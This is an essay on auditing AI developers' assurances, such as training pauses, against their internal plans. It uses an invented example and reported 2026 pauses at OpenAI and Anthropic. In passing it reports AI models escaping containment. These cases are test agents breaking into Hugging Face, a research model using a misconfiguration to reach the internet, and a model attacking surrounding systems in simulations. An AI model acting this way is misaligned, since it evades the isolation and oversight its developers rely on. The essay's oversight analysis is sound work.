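# Checking an AI developer's assurances against its internal plans

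## Assurances, internal plans and the gap between them

Companies that build advanced AI often tell the public, governments and outside experts what they will and will not do with it. They may say that they have halted a risky project, or that they will not release any model before certain tests. Auditing such statements against a company's internal plans is a new and still unsettled practice. Part of the work is technical, such as examining computer logs, but much of it involves finding out what managers have decided and whom they have told.

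An *assurance* is a developer's statement, to the public or to an assessor, about what it does, has done or will do. An *internal plan* is a course of action that people with authority in the company have approved or are preparing. A *directive* is an instruction from someone with authority for staff to carry out, change or drop a plan. A *gap* is a difference between an assurance and the internal plan in force at the same time. An *assessor* is an outside person or body that looks for gaps; other writers use the terms auditor, evaluator or inspector. Some assessors work inside the company for a period. Six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR do so at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

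*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. This definition works well enough for a figure for computing power but less well for a commitment, because a promise about April is neither true nor false in March. That timing problem causes most of the difficulty in checking assurances against plans.

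### The actions that assurances are about

A *developer* here is a company that trains the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold by computing power, at more than 10^26 operations for one model. The law covers a company once it has begun a training run on which it *intends* to use that much, so coverage depends partly on the company's intentions. Brundage and colleagues prefer to set the threshold by capability because, they argue, it tracks risk more directly. They count general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

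A *training run* is the long computation that produces a model. Chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The first phase, pre-training, can last months and use tens of thousands of specialised chips, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei explained in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Fine-tuning follows, much of it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

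A model may now do harm before anybody uses it, because models in training write code and operate software tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model had used a mistake in the system's configuration to get some access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that during research the company cannot yet rely on a model's alignment, meaning its disposition to behave as intended, so it depends heavily on isolating and monitoring the model. Theft is a separate worry, because copying a model's weights is enough to steal it.

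*Release*, or external deployment, makes a model available to people outside the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes standalone models, applications and services in this category. The familiar danger is misuse, for example by a customer who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

*Internal use* is less familiar. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Staff may work with versions that lack the public product's safeguards, including versions trained to comply with every request. The model may also have much wider permissions, such as access to the company's code, its chips or the training of its successor. Stix and colleagues admit that much of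 this is conjecture, since companies publish so little about it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) criticises the same lack of visibility.

A developer could promise not to deploy a model, keep that promise literally, and still use the model internally in ways that worry people. In SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a company whose engineers use an unreleased model all day has not deployed it. The law covers internal use through separate duties, such as sending a state office regular summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. Stix and colleagues, who reviewed more than 20 legal texts before SB 53 passed, found that most left room for a broader reading of "deploy".

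### An invented example

In an invented case, a developer announces on 1 March that it has stopped its largest training run and will not resume it until an outside assessor is satisfied with its safeguards. On 20 March, while the assessor is still working, the developer's leadership tells a team to prepare the restart. The directive does not require the assessor's approval before the restart.

Real companies have given assurances of roughly this type. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold in August 2026 while it tested safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* adds that the company may extend the delay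 if it is not satisfied with its own progress by then. Anthropic would therefore be judging itself. The March example relies on an outside judge, which makes the assurance stronger and also gives the leadership something to evade.

On 20 March nothing has resumed. The chips are idle or busy with other work, and a visitor to the data centre would find the public statement accurate, because only the plan has changed. If the directive had told the team to be ready for the day the assessor approves, there would be no gap between the plan and the statement, although the team's work that week might look the same.

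### Capacity, conduct, plans and later decisions

An outsider who asks whether the March developer "can be trusted" may want to know what it can do, what it has done, what it now plans, or what it will decide later. Some of these questions are much more likely to be answerable than others.

Capacity is the easiest to establish. An assessor can count chips, test models and ask whether the developer still has the saved weights needed to continue the run. These checks are of little help in the example, because a developer that has honestly stopped and one that is about to restart own the same chips. Capacity would be decisive only if the developer had given some of it up, for instance by deleting the saved weights.

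Past conduct also leaves evidence, often plenty of it, because a large run uses electricity, money and chip time, and produces logs. Proving that a run did *not* happen takes more work, since the assessor has to account for the chips that could have carried it out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a shortcut. To show that somebody refrained from a certain kind of AI development, it can be enough to establish how much computing went to development and how much to other purposes, and then examine only the development share in detail, without confirming what the rest was for.

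A present plan is harder to check because it may exist only as a spoken agreement, which leaves no evidence except the memories of those who made it. Messages between leaders, a budget or a scheduled job would provide something to find. Company records can be surprisingly frank. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI, accusing its leaders of betraying a shared vision that it remain a nonprofit, the trial brought out emails, text messages and diary entries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). But the case is a poor precedent for judging assurances, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the verdict leaves open whether anyone had given him a false one.

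An assessor cannot find a later decision in any document, because nobody has made it yet. On 1 March the leaders may not know what they will want on 20 March. The assessor can only estimate the odds of a reversal from their incentives, their record and any rules that would make one harder.

Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, makes a useful concession to this fact in a solo paper, *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. Brundage writes that outsiders should be confident that a developer's statements about risk and use are complete and accurate, and that the developer has no current plan to harm others intentionally. The requirement for the future is weaker, namely that if the plan were to change, there should be visible signs early enough for others to act. Brundage has deliberate harm in mind, which a premature restart need not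 be, but the same standard suits the March example because it requires warning, which a company can arrange to give, rather than proof that the company will never change its mind.

The warning has to come quickly because, as Brundage and colleagues caution, an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of being correct. In the example, this happens after 19 days.

### How an assurance and a plan come apart

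The gap is clearest when an assurance was *false when given*. Suppose that on 1 March the leadership had already approved a restart for April, whatever the assessor might say. Anyone who drafted the announcement knowing this was lying, but a spokesperson may have repeated in good faith what a better-informed colleague supplied.

In the example as first told, the assurance was true and the leaders meant it when they gave it on 1 March, but it was *overtaken* when they changed course with a new directive on 20 March. Nobody lied on either date. If the company repeats the assurance on 25 March, however, it is making a new, false statement, so an overtaken assurance can become a lie merely because nobody told the press office.

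Anthropic's safety policy provides a real example of a later decision departing from an earlier promise. In September 2023 the company promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having defined ASL-4 in the form it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also included "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a threshold was near, and that these were missing. Whoever is right, readers could compare the two policies because both were public, unlike the directive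 of 20 March.

Leaders may also give an assurance sincerely but never pass it on to the staff who must act on it. The chief executive might announce the stop without anyone instructing the engineers who run the chips. The plan approved in January would then still be in the scheduling software, and the run would start again after routine maintenance. This is the gap that an interview with an honest chief executive is least likely to uncover, and the sign of it is a missing order. By contrast, Anthropic's announced delay came with instructions that staff could hardly overlook. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, though the figure is Anthropic's own.

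All three gaps can lead to the same dangerous restart, but the law treats them differently. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This covers the lie of 1 March but probably not the honest announcement that later events made untrue. The law gives firmer protection to promises in the safety framework that large developers must publish, because those developers must comply with the framework and publish any material change within 30 days. But a company that amended its framework on 20 March could wait until 19 April to disclose the change, and by then a run might have been going for weeks.

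### False clearance and false alarm

An assessor can make two kinds of error. In a *false clearance*, the assessor reports no gap when there is one, for example by examining the March developer on 25 March, missing the directive and concluding that the assurance holds. In a *false alarm*, the assessor reports a gap when there is none, for example by concluding that a developer is preparing for an unapproved restart when the restart has been approved.

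A false clearance mostly harms people who had no part in the inspection. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders bear the risks of these systems but have little ability to scrutinise them. A false clearance leaves outsiders worse off than no inspection would have, because some of them will become less cautious. It also harms rival developers who held back their own runs because they believed everyone had stopped.

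A false alarm may force a developer to extend a halt that was not needed. Amodei called even a six-week postponement substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Investors do not always punish delay. HuffPost Greece, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose 8% after its announcement. But Anthropic had chosen that delay and presented it as prudence, and investors would presumably react differently to an outside finding that a company had broken its word. A false alarm also damages the assessor's credibility, so the next warning may be ignored even if it is correct.

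How often each error occurs depends on how common gaps are. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 assurances conceal a gap, and that a method detects 80% of gaps but wrongly reports one in 10% of the sound cases. The assessor raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. About seven alarms in ten are therefore mistaken, which is a good reason to investigate an alarm further before anyone publishes it. Of the 865 assurances cleared, 10 conceal a gap. Clearance is still useful because it lowers the chance of a gap from 5% to about 1.2%.

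Those figures apply only if a developer with a gap makes no special effort to hide it. If concealment cuts the detection rate to 20%, the assessor clears 895 developers, of whom 40, or about 4.5%, have a gap. Outsiders then know barely more than they did at the start. The assessor would still fairly often find gaps caused by honest confusion, such as an order that was never sent, but would miss most deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit and claim only for the highest that it could rule out materially significant deception. They say that neither that level nor the one below it is feasible yet.

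## Turning an assurance into claims that can be checked

An assessor cannot yet check the announcement of 1 March in the invented example, because its wording leaves unclear what would count as evidence against it. For example, a short test that starts from the stopped run's saved weights might or might not count as resuming the run. The assessor and the developer have to agree on such points in writing before the assessor looks for evidence, because a developer that settles them later can pick the answers that fit what it did.

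Vague promises are hard to judge consistently, even for readers with no stake in the outcome. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on promises they had made to the US government. Two researchers independently made each of the 480 judgements and disagreed on about a quarter of them. The team identifies ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement.

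### Eight parts of a claim

The assessor writes down whom the assurance binds, which act it rules out, which models or runs it covers, what threshold applies, when it starts and ends, what exceptions it allows, who may lift it and whom the developer must tell. The assessor then writes an observation that would contradict each part. If nobody can think of one, that part is too vague to check and needs rewording. The result for the March example might look like this.

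| Part | The March assurance, restated | An observation that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The developer, its subsidiaries and any contractor or cloud company working for it | A contractor continues the run on rented chips |
| Act | Nobody will run a job that changes the weights saved on 1 March | A job loads the saved weights and writes new ones |
| Models or runs | The run with a stated internal name, and any copy or continuation of it under another name | A "new" run begins from the same weights |
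| Threshold | The safeguards must pass a list of tests that both sides agreed on 1 March | Managers treat the condition as met although a listed test has failed |
| Dates | From 09:00 on 1 March until the assessor's written approval | Logs show the run still going at noon on 1 March |
| Exceptions | Test jobs of under an hour, after which staff delete the new weights | A "test" lasts six hours, or somebody keeps its weights |
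| Who may lift it | The named assessor alone, in writing | A directive provides for a restart without that approval |
| Whom the developer must tell | The engineers who run the chips, on 1 March; the assessor, within a day of any directive that changes the plan | An engineer never received the order to stop, or the assessor first hears in April of a directive from March |

Much of the middle column, including the one-hour tests and the one-day notice, goes beyond the announcement. The assessor should label these additions and ask the developer to accept them. An assessor will raise false alarms by privately adopting a strict reading and later holding the developer to it, and will give false clearances by accepting the loosest reading. If the developer refuses to fill in a part, the assessor can report the refusal so that readers can judge how much the assurance was worth.

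The directive of 20 March contradicts the line about who may lift the stop, because the leadership has taken back a decision it had publicly given to the assessor. It also contradicts the line about notice if nobody tells the assessor by 21 March. It does not contradict the line about the act, because nobody has changed any weights yet. Without the restatement, the leadership could correctly answer that, under the assurance's original wording, preparing to resume is not resuming.

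The table also mixes claims about the past with promises, which nobody can verify yet. But the assessor can turn part of the promise about restarts into a claim about the present, that no plan in force today provides for a restart without approval, and ask the developer to reconfirm it every week.

Precise claims can make an assurance easier to evade, because the developer knows exactly where the limits are. For example, a developer could evade the March assurance by training a slightly smaller model from scratch on the same data, which the table does not forbid. No list of forbidden runs can cover every variation, so it helps to record the purpose of the stop as well, which here is to ensure that no comparable model is trained behind untested safeguards. The assessor can then report conduct that follows the wording but defeats the purpose, and should say that this is a judgement and not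 a proven breach.

### What OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a real test of the procedure. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and during development too for a model at the Critical level.

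OpenAI gave the main assurances on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It wrote that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment" and that its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold. These are separate claims because they concern different runs and the pauses end differently.

In the claim about the two-week pause, the phrase "intended for deployment" limits which models were covered. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shortened it to "deployment-focused". In its technical account of the July incident, OpenAI traced the activity to an internal research model from a group "not intended for public release". The two-week pause therefore appears to have excluded the kind of model that caused the incident.

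In the same August post, OpenAI said that immediately after the incident it had also paused frontier-model inference (running a model to obtain outputs) in research clusters wherever the model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could resume. Reinforcement learning depends on inference, because the model has to attempt tasks, so this pause presumably stopped a good deal of research training as well. An assessor would still have to restate it as a separate claim, with its own dates and exceptions.

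OpenAI did not publish a start or end date for the two-week pause. Axios reported that OpenAI had first mentioned pausing some work earlier in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, placed the two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Even with perfect electricity readings from every OpenAI data centre, an outsider would not have known which two weeks to examine. OpenAI also named no one with authority to end the pause and mentioned no outside check.

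OpenAI also changed its description of what it had paused, which by 1 September was "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)". This is broader than the August wording because it is not limited to models meant for deployment, but it is also vaguer because "certain" could mean most of the training or very little of it. Both descriptions may be accurate, but an assessor would have to check each one separately.

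### The large run that restarted on 28 August

OpenAI did give a condition for its largest run. It said it was conducting smaller training runs and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour, validate safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment "before proceeding". It restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after that statement, and disclosed the restart on 1 September. Restarting so soon is not evidence of a breach, because OpenAI had not promised to wait for a minimum period.

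An assessor would still have reason to ask about two details in OpenAI's September account, which says that the company "restarted" a run that was "previously paused". In August the run was described as "planned", which suggests that it had not begun. Perhaps it had begun and then stopped, in which case the assessor would want to know when.

An outsider also cannot show that OpenAI broke its condition for restarting the run, because the company never specified how much evidence of alignment would be enough. OpenAI wrote that the restart followed new safety and security requirements, but did not state what further evidence of alignment it had required. It did publish results for Astra from simulations that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI said the larger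 runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so these results do not show how the model in the restarted run behaved.

OpenAI made a more checkable claim in its August post. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, on any model at least as capable as Sol. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, they "are expected to pause the activity". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described the same rule more firmly, as calling for an immediate pause. An assessor should also settle in advance whether the pause is expected or required. Still, the claim has a threshold, a scope and a time limit, so an assessor with the alert records could contradict it by finding one unresolved alert after which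 a run continued for an hour.

### The September pause and its end

OpenAI stopped work again after a research model gained limited internet access in September. According to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, the company halted all training, evaluation and tool-use inference on its top models from 20 September. This pause is much wider than the two-week one announced in August. It covers evaluation and inference as well as training, and applies whether or not OpenAI means to release the model.

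A pause of that scope does not cover inference without tools, so staff could have kept querying these models. Neither SnipVote nor The Straits Times lists the "most capable models", so readers cannot tell whether the pause covered a model slightly weaker than the best. The assessor would ask for the names of the models the pause covered and of every training job that continued.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October. The public learned this from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which appeared on 23 October. For 22 days, anyone relying on the September announcement would have believed that the most capable models were still idle. Under a notice rule like the one in the March table, that delay would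 have been a breach even if the restart was justified.

Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It described full safety cases (structured arguments from evidence about a system's risks) as an aspiration. "Should be required" is an opinion about good practice, and OpenAI could hold it without having had such a document on 1 October. An assessor could ask to see the document and check its date.

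Later statements leave the question of authority open. In November OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group. An outsider cannot tell from "may" whether the group can block a restart. The company has also said it will keep frontier training off the internet until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it did not describe those safeguards, as Engadget pointed out in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Outsiders will therefore have no way to dispute a claim that the condition has been met.

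Little outside evidence confirms any of these pauses. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that members of OpenAI's technical staff said at the Black Hat cybersecurity conference in early August that the company was slowing testing while it upgraded its security practices. This agrees with the later announcements, but it also comes from OpenAI. METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each had a researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, quite possibly during the two-week pause. But CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes them as examining the monitoring system, not as checking whether training had stopped.

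tbreak, a technology site, quoted Gina Neff, who directs a centre for technology and democracy at Cambridge, as calling the August announcement "the case for safety by press release". That seems too harsh if it implies that nothing happened, since OpenAI described delays and engineering work in some detail and later volunteered that it had restarted the large run. As a description of what outsiders could verify at the time, it is about right.

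### Telling a contingency plan from a plan in force

Suppose the assessor of the March developer finds a document titled "Restart". It may be a contingency plan, which describes what staff would do if the assessor gave approval, or it may be a plan in force, which staff are already carrying out. Several signs help to tell them apart:

- **Approval.** A planner can draft a contingency plan alone. Once somebody with authority over the run has approved the restart itself, and not merely the drafting, the plan is probably in force.
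- **Budget.** An estimate of what a restart would cost is weak evidence. Money that managers have moved from another project is much stronger.
- **Date.** "Ten days after approval" is a contingency. "14 April" is not, unless the document explains what happens if approval has not arrived by then.
- **Named staff.** A list of roles costs nothing to write, whereas taking six engineers off other work for the restart is expensive.
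- **Irreversible steps.** A developer that has signed a non-refundable contract for chip time, or promised customers the finished model by June, has made it costly not to go ahead.

The assessor can also ask what would happen if nobody gave another order. If the run would start anyway, the plan is in force, even if it is an old schedule that the leaders forgot about and nobody cancelled. This test misses cases where leaders have firmly decided to restart but are holding back the last instruction until the morning of the restart, so the assessor still needs the other signs.

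The obvious objection is that a prudent company prepares for steps it does not intend to take. Armies plan for wars they hope to avoid, and a developer that had not prepared for a restart might do it badly once it was allowed to go ahead. Some of the preparation may also be safety work. OpenAI's preparations for its large run included stricter isolation and wider monitoring, and it would be wrong to count those against the company.

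The objection is right about weak signs. In an invented example, an assessor puts the chance that a developer plans to restart without approval at 5%. If every developer with such a plan has a written restart document, but so do 90% of developers without such a plan, finding the document raises the chance only to about 5.5%. If 60% of developers with such a plan have booked chips for a fixed date regardless of approval, but only 5% of the others have, finding that booking raises the chance from 5% to about 39%. The assessor should therefore look for preparations that a merely prudent company would rarely make. An innocent explanation is still more likely than not after the booking is found, so the assessor would question the managers next.

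Prudence also doesn't explain some of what an assessor might find. A company preparing for uncertainty would also prepare for a refusal, for example by deciding what else the chips could do until summer. If every budget and schedule assumes that the run restarts, the company isn't planning for both outcomes. In the March example, prudence can explain why the leadership told a team to get ready, but not why the directive left out the assessor's approval, since including it would have taken only one sentence. The omission could still be careless. The assessor can ask the leadership to send a corrected directive, and an honest leadership has little reason to refuse. A correction doesn't prove that the leaders meant well all along, but it does change the instruction that staff will follow.

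Even a genuine contingency plan reduces the warning that outsiders get. If the chips are reserved and the team is assembled, the leadership can have a job running within hours of changing its mind. The developer could therefore give the assessor its contingency plans in advance and state what would trigger each one. The assessor would then know how quickly the developer could reverse course, and would have good reason to suspect any undisclosed restart plan.

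Whether an internal plan contradicts an assurance depends on the assurance's original wording. On 18 August, OpenAI openly called its large run planned and described the work it was doing "before proceeding", so it was planning to go ahead once certain conditions were met. If an assessor had found chips booked for 28 August, the booking would have been consistent with that statement, provided that OpenAI was prepared to postpone it if its tests went badly. At the March developer, the same booking would contradict the assurance unless it depended on the outside assessor's approval.

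### Missing public evidence

Outsiders can compare a company's promises with what it publishes. The fullest study of this kind, by Wang and colleagues, covers 16 companies that signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. None of the commitments came with criteria for judging whether a company had kept it, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and wrote criteria for each. For the promise to empower "trust and safety teams", for instance, a company had to publicly identify such a team and document that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection met these criteria.

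The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, but it had signed only in July 2024, at least ten months after the others.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The discrepancy appears to come from Palantir, since the text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero, but the tables give it full marks. The average is 17% if Palantir's score is counted as zero and 22.9% if it is counted as 100%.

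A zero meant that the researchers had found no sufficient public document, so the scores don't show that ten or eleven companies left their weights unprotected. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such a document. They also have a good reason not to describe their security in detail, since doing so could help a thief. Suppose that 80 of 100 companies protect their weights properly, that 20 of those 80 publish the details, and that the 20 companies without proper protection publish nothing. That leaves 80 silent companies, of which 60 are keeping their promise. Learning that a company is silent therefore lowers the chance that it is complying from 80% to 75%, which is too little to justify an accusation.

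How much can be inferred from a company's silence depends on how likely it would be to publish proof if it had kept its promise. All 16 companies published accounts of what their models could do, which is good advertising, so silence from one of them would have been notable. Companies have less to gain from publishing evidence of an insider-threat programme, so silence there is less informative. According to the researchers, only Anthropic indicated that it had such a programme, and OpenAI, which scored highest overall, did not earn that point.

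A high score can also mislead. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many passed because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did averaged 83.9%. Even where the promise applied, points depended on the company's own documents, so the scores measure disclosure better than conduct.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it, and that companies report publicly on what they have done. If a company promises a public report within six months and doesn't publish one, outsiders can tell that it broke its promise without needing access to the company.

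## What outside assessors may see and publish

Anyone can notice that a promised report never appeared, but outsiders can't see an internal directive like the one of 20 March. An assessor can find such a directive only with access to the right records or people, and can tell the public about it only if free to publish. For now, developers themselves decide most of what assessors may see and publish, and the terms they have offered differ widely.

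### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels, based on how confident one can be in the conclusions. Assessors at the higher levels see more, stay longer and rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost figures as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What assessors see | What they cannot detect |
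|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model; written statements by the company; an organisation chart; key staff, on who reports to whom | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed training runs; practice that differs from the documents |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; records of compute allocation and of decisions; staff from several departments | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud; problems outside the samples |
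| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model; any system, process or decision; continuing access to internal communications about safety and security; full compute accounting | Extremely sophisticated deception, with compromised monitoring or several parties colluding; compromised hardware suppliers |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything at level 3, for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; the chips themselves; facilities, at short notice | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

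The team writes in general terms that audits at the lower two levels are "less likely" to detect fraud than honest error, but its detailed descriptions are blunter. Assessors at the first level take the company's statements largely at face value, and those at the second assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Either audit could give a clean report to a company whose leaders had lied.

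In the March example, an assessor at the first level would receive written statements about training, which the leaders could sign on 25 March as easily as they had made the announcement. An assessor at the second level would also read some records of decisions, which might include the directive. If the company has 200 such records and three mention the restart, an assessor who reads 20 chosen at random has about a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the three, but the chance may be zero if the company chooses the 20.

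The third level is the lowest that suits the problem. Assessors would review decisions about training runs as the company made them, and could ask for any document. They would probably learn of the directive within days, unless the leaders had kept it out of writing. The fourth level adds bounties for whistleblowers and protection against forged records. But many of its additions are ways to catch hidden computing, and a plan that two executives have agreed on in conversation doesn't involve any computing yet.

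Brundage and colleagues published this scheme in January 2026. They thought the second level might be practical by mid-2026, the third possibly in early 2027 and the fourth possibly in late 2027, if companies and funders invested enough. They write that a very sceptical party would still not rely on the third level when the stakes were very high.

### From testing models to working inside companies

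Until recently, outside assessors mostly examined models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety-critical capabilities and safeguards. Some assessments are still that narrow. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR's study of Claude Opus 5.5 dealt with whether the model could speed up AI research and expressly left out whether it follows its intended goals. Even a careful study of this kind cannot show when Anthropic plans to start its next training run.

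METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risks from AI agents these companies use internally. Assessors later worked on OpenAI's premises during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

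The missing transcripts may not have been left out deliberately, but their absence shows how much a short visit can miss. The researchers could tell that the transcripts were incomplete, but an assessor looking for a changed plan may have no way to notice that one email is missing. Even the fuller set was too much for the researchers to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their report as saying that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

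Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its article *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. More broadly, the article argued that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. To address this, Apollo proposed giving assessors the same access as employees.

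Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to bring assessors inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate a concern. In the March example, the assurance stopped matching the plan after 19 days, so quarterly reports alone would be too slow and the way to escalate would matter more.

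### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October 2026. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network inside a model). This description comes from Anthropic, and METR did not immediately comment on it.

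Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the assessors may challenge them publicly. METR, in the highest tier, has employee-like access and similar publication rights.

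Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR may question those publicly as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

A finding about "practices" could include whether Anthropic does what it has announced, so METR's remit seems wide enough to cover a directive like that of 20 March. It is less certain that METR would see such a directive. A risk-assessment team presumably hears about a large training run before it starts, since somebody has to assess the model, but it may never read messages between executives or papers for the board.

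Excluding privileged material also hinders checks of plans more than checks of models. Suppose the leaders of the March developer ask their lawyer whether an April restart would contradict the announcement. The lawyer's reply might be the clearest evidence that they knew about the gap, but the assessor could not read it. Companies have good reason to protect legal advice, because executives may stop asking for it if they fear that outsiders will read it. An assessor could still request a list of the withheld documents with their dates, authors and recipients, as opposing parties in a lawsuit commonly do. A burst of legal correspondence on 19 March about the restart would at least help the assessor decide what to ask next.

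On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, METR's access probably falls between the second and third levels. It is much broader than an inspection of samples. But at the third level, several accredited organisations would take part in an engagement lasting years, and assessors would see the inner workings of every model and could examine any decision.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

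| Assessor | What it examines | Staff and time | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A first phase on that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
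| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a follow-on of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 | A report on released models only, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to monitor and debug them | Interpretability researchers inside the company | Findings as the work proceeds, although OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

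All four deal mainly with models. Apollo, for instance, will assess claims that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims could all be true while OpenAI's leadership prepared to break a public promise.

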